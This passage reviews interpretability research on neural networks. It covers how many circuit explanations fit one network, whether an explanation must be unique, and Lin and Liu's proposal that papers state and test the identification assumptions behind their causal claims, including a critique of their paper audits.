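The circuit counts in these later searches are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further.

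An exhaustive search of a large network is impossible. A partial test used a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. A search of only its last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits. Whether language models have as many explanations for a given behaviour is unknown.

The totals also include some differences that may not matter. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can compute the same thing twice, in which case both explanations may be true. Cases where the same neurons fit different algorithms are harder to dismiss. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle these cases, since in their experiments simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one.

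#### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that it doesn't, because an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues partly relied on this view in their later reply about the subspace patching illusion, when they defended directions found by DAS as useful for prediction and control.

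If two alignments both pass every swap, each correctly predicts the results of its own swaps, so a researcher who wants to know what a particular edit will do seems to have no need to choose between them. The researcher can say that the network is consistent with an algorithm, but has not shown that this is the algorithm the network uses.

The choice between explanations does matter when they predict different results for something nobody has tested, such as an unfamiliar prompt or a different edit. A researcher who knows about both explanations can look for such a case and test it. Someone who stopped after finding the first wouldn't know that this test was needed. Researchers who want a unique explanation could add stricter requirements, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring them to account for the parts of the network that their explanation leaves out.

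### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and they distinguish validation from identification. Validation measures how well an explanation performs, while identification concerns whether the evidence singles out that explanation. A high IIA validates an explanation, but claiming that it identifies the network's mechanism requires further assumptions, such as that the search found a real alignment and not an artefact of optimisation.

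They propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors would list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

In an audit of ten well-known papers, coded by one person, none had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four discussed none. Five used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing validation from causal support, and another three did so in part.

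Lin and Liu chose these papers themselves, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Some of their codes are also disputable. For example, they classify the Alpaca study as having neither a test that could refute its assumptions nor a sensitivity analysis. But that study tested its alignments in new settings and on random networks, and either check could have undermined its conclusions.

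A larger audit of 30 papers had two coders. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was low on whether a paper states its assumptions:

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute them? | 77% | 0.52 |
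| Does it use validation in place of identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 substituted validation for identification, depending on how one resolves the disagreements. Lin and Liu interpret the low agreement on assumptions as further evidence that papers don't state them clearly. Low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

The larger audit also can't support its most striking result, that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year, and such a section would normally be in the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge this limit but still describe the result as robust.

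Their recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, as they point out, and it suits the problems with alignment maps well. A study that uses DAS could state which maps it allowed and why, how many algorithms it tried, and which changes to the inputs the alignment should survive. Readers could then see, for example, that a conclusion depends on the network representing a variable linearly, and look for evidence of whether it does.
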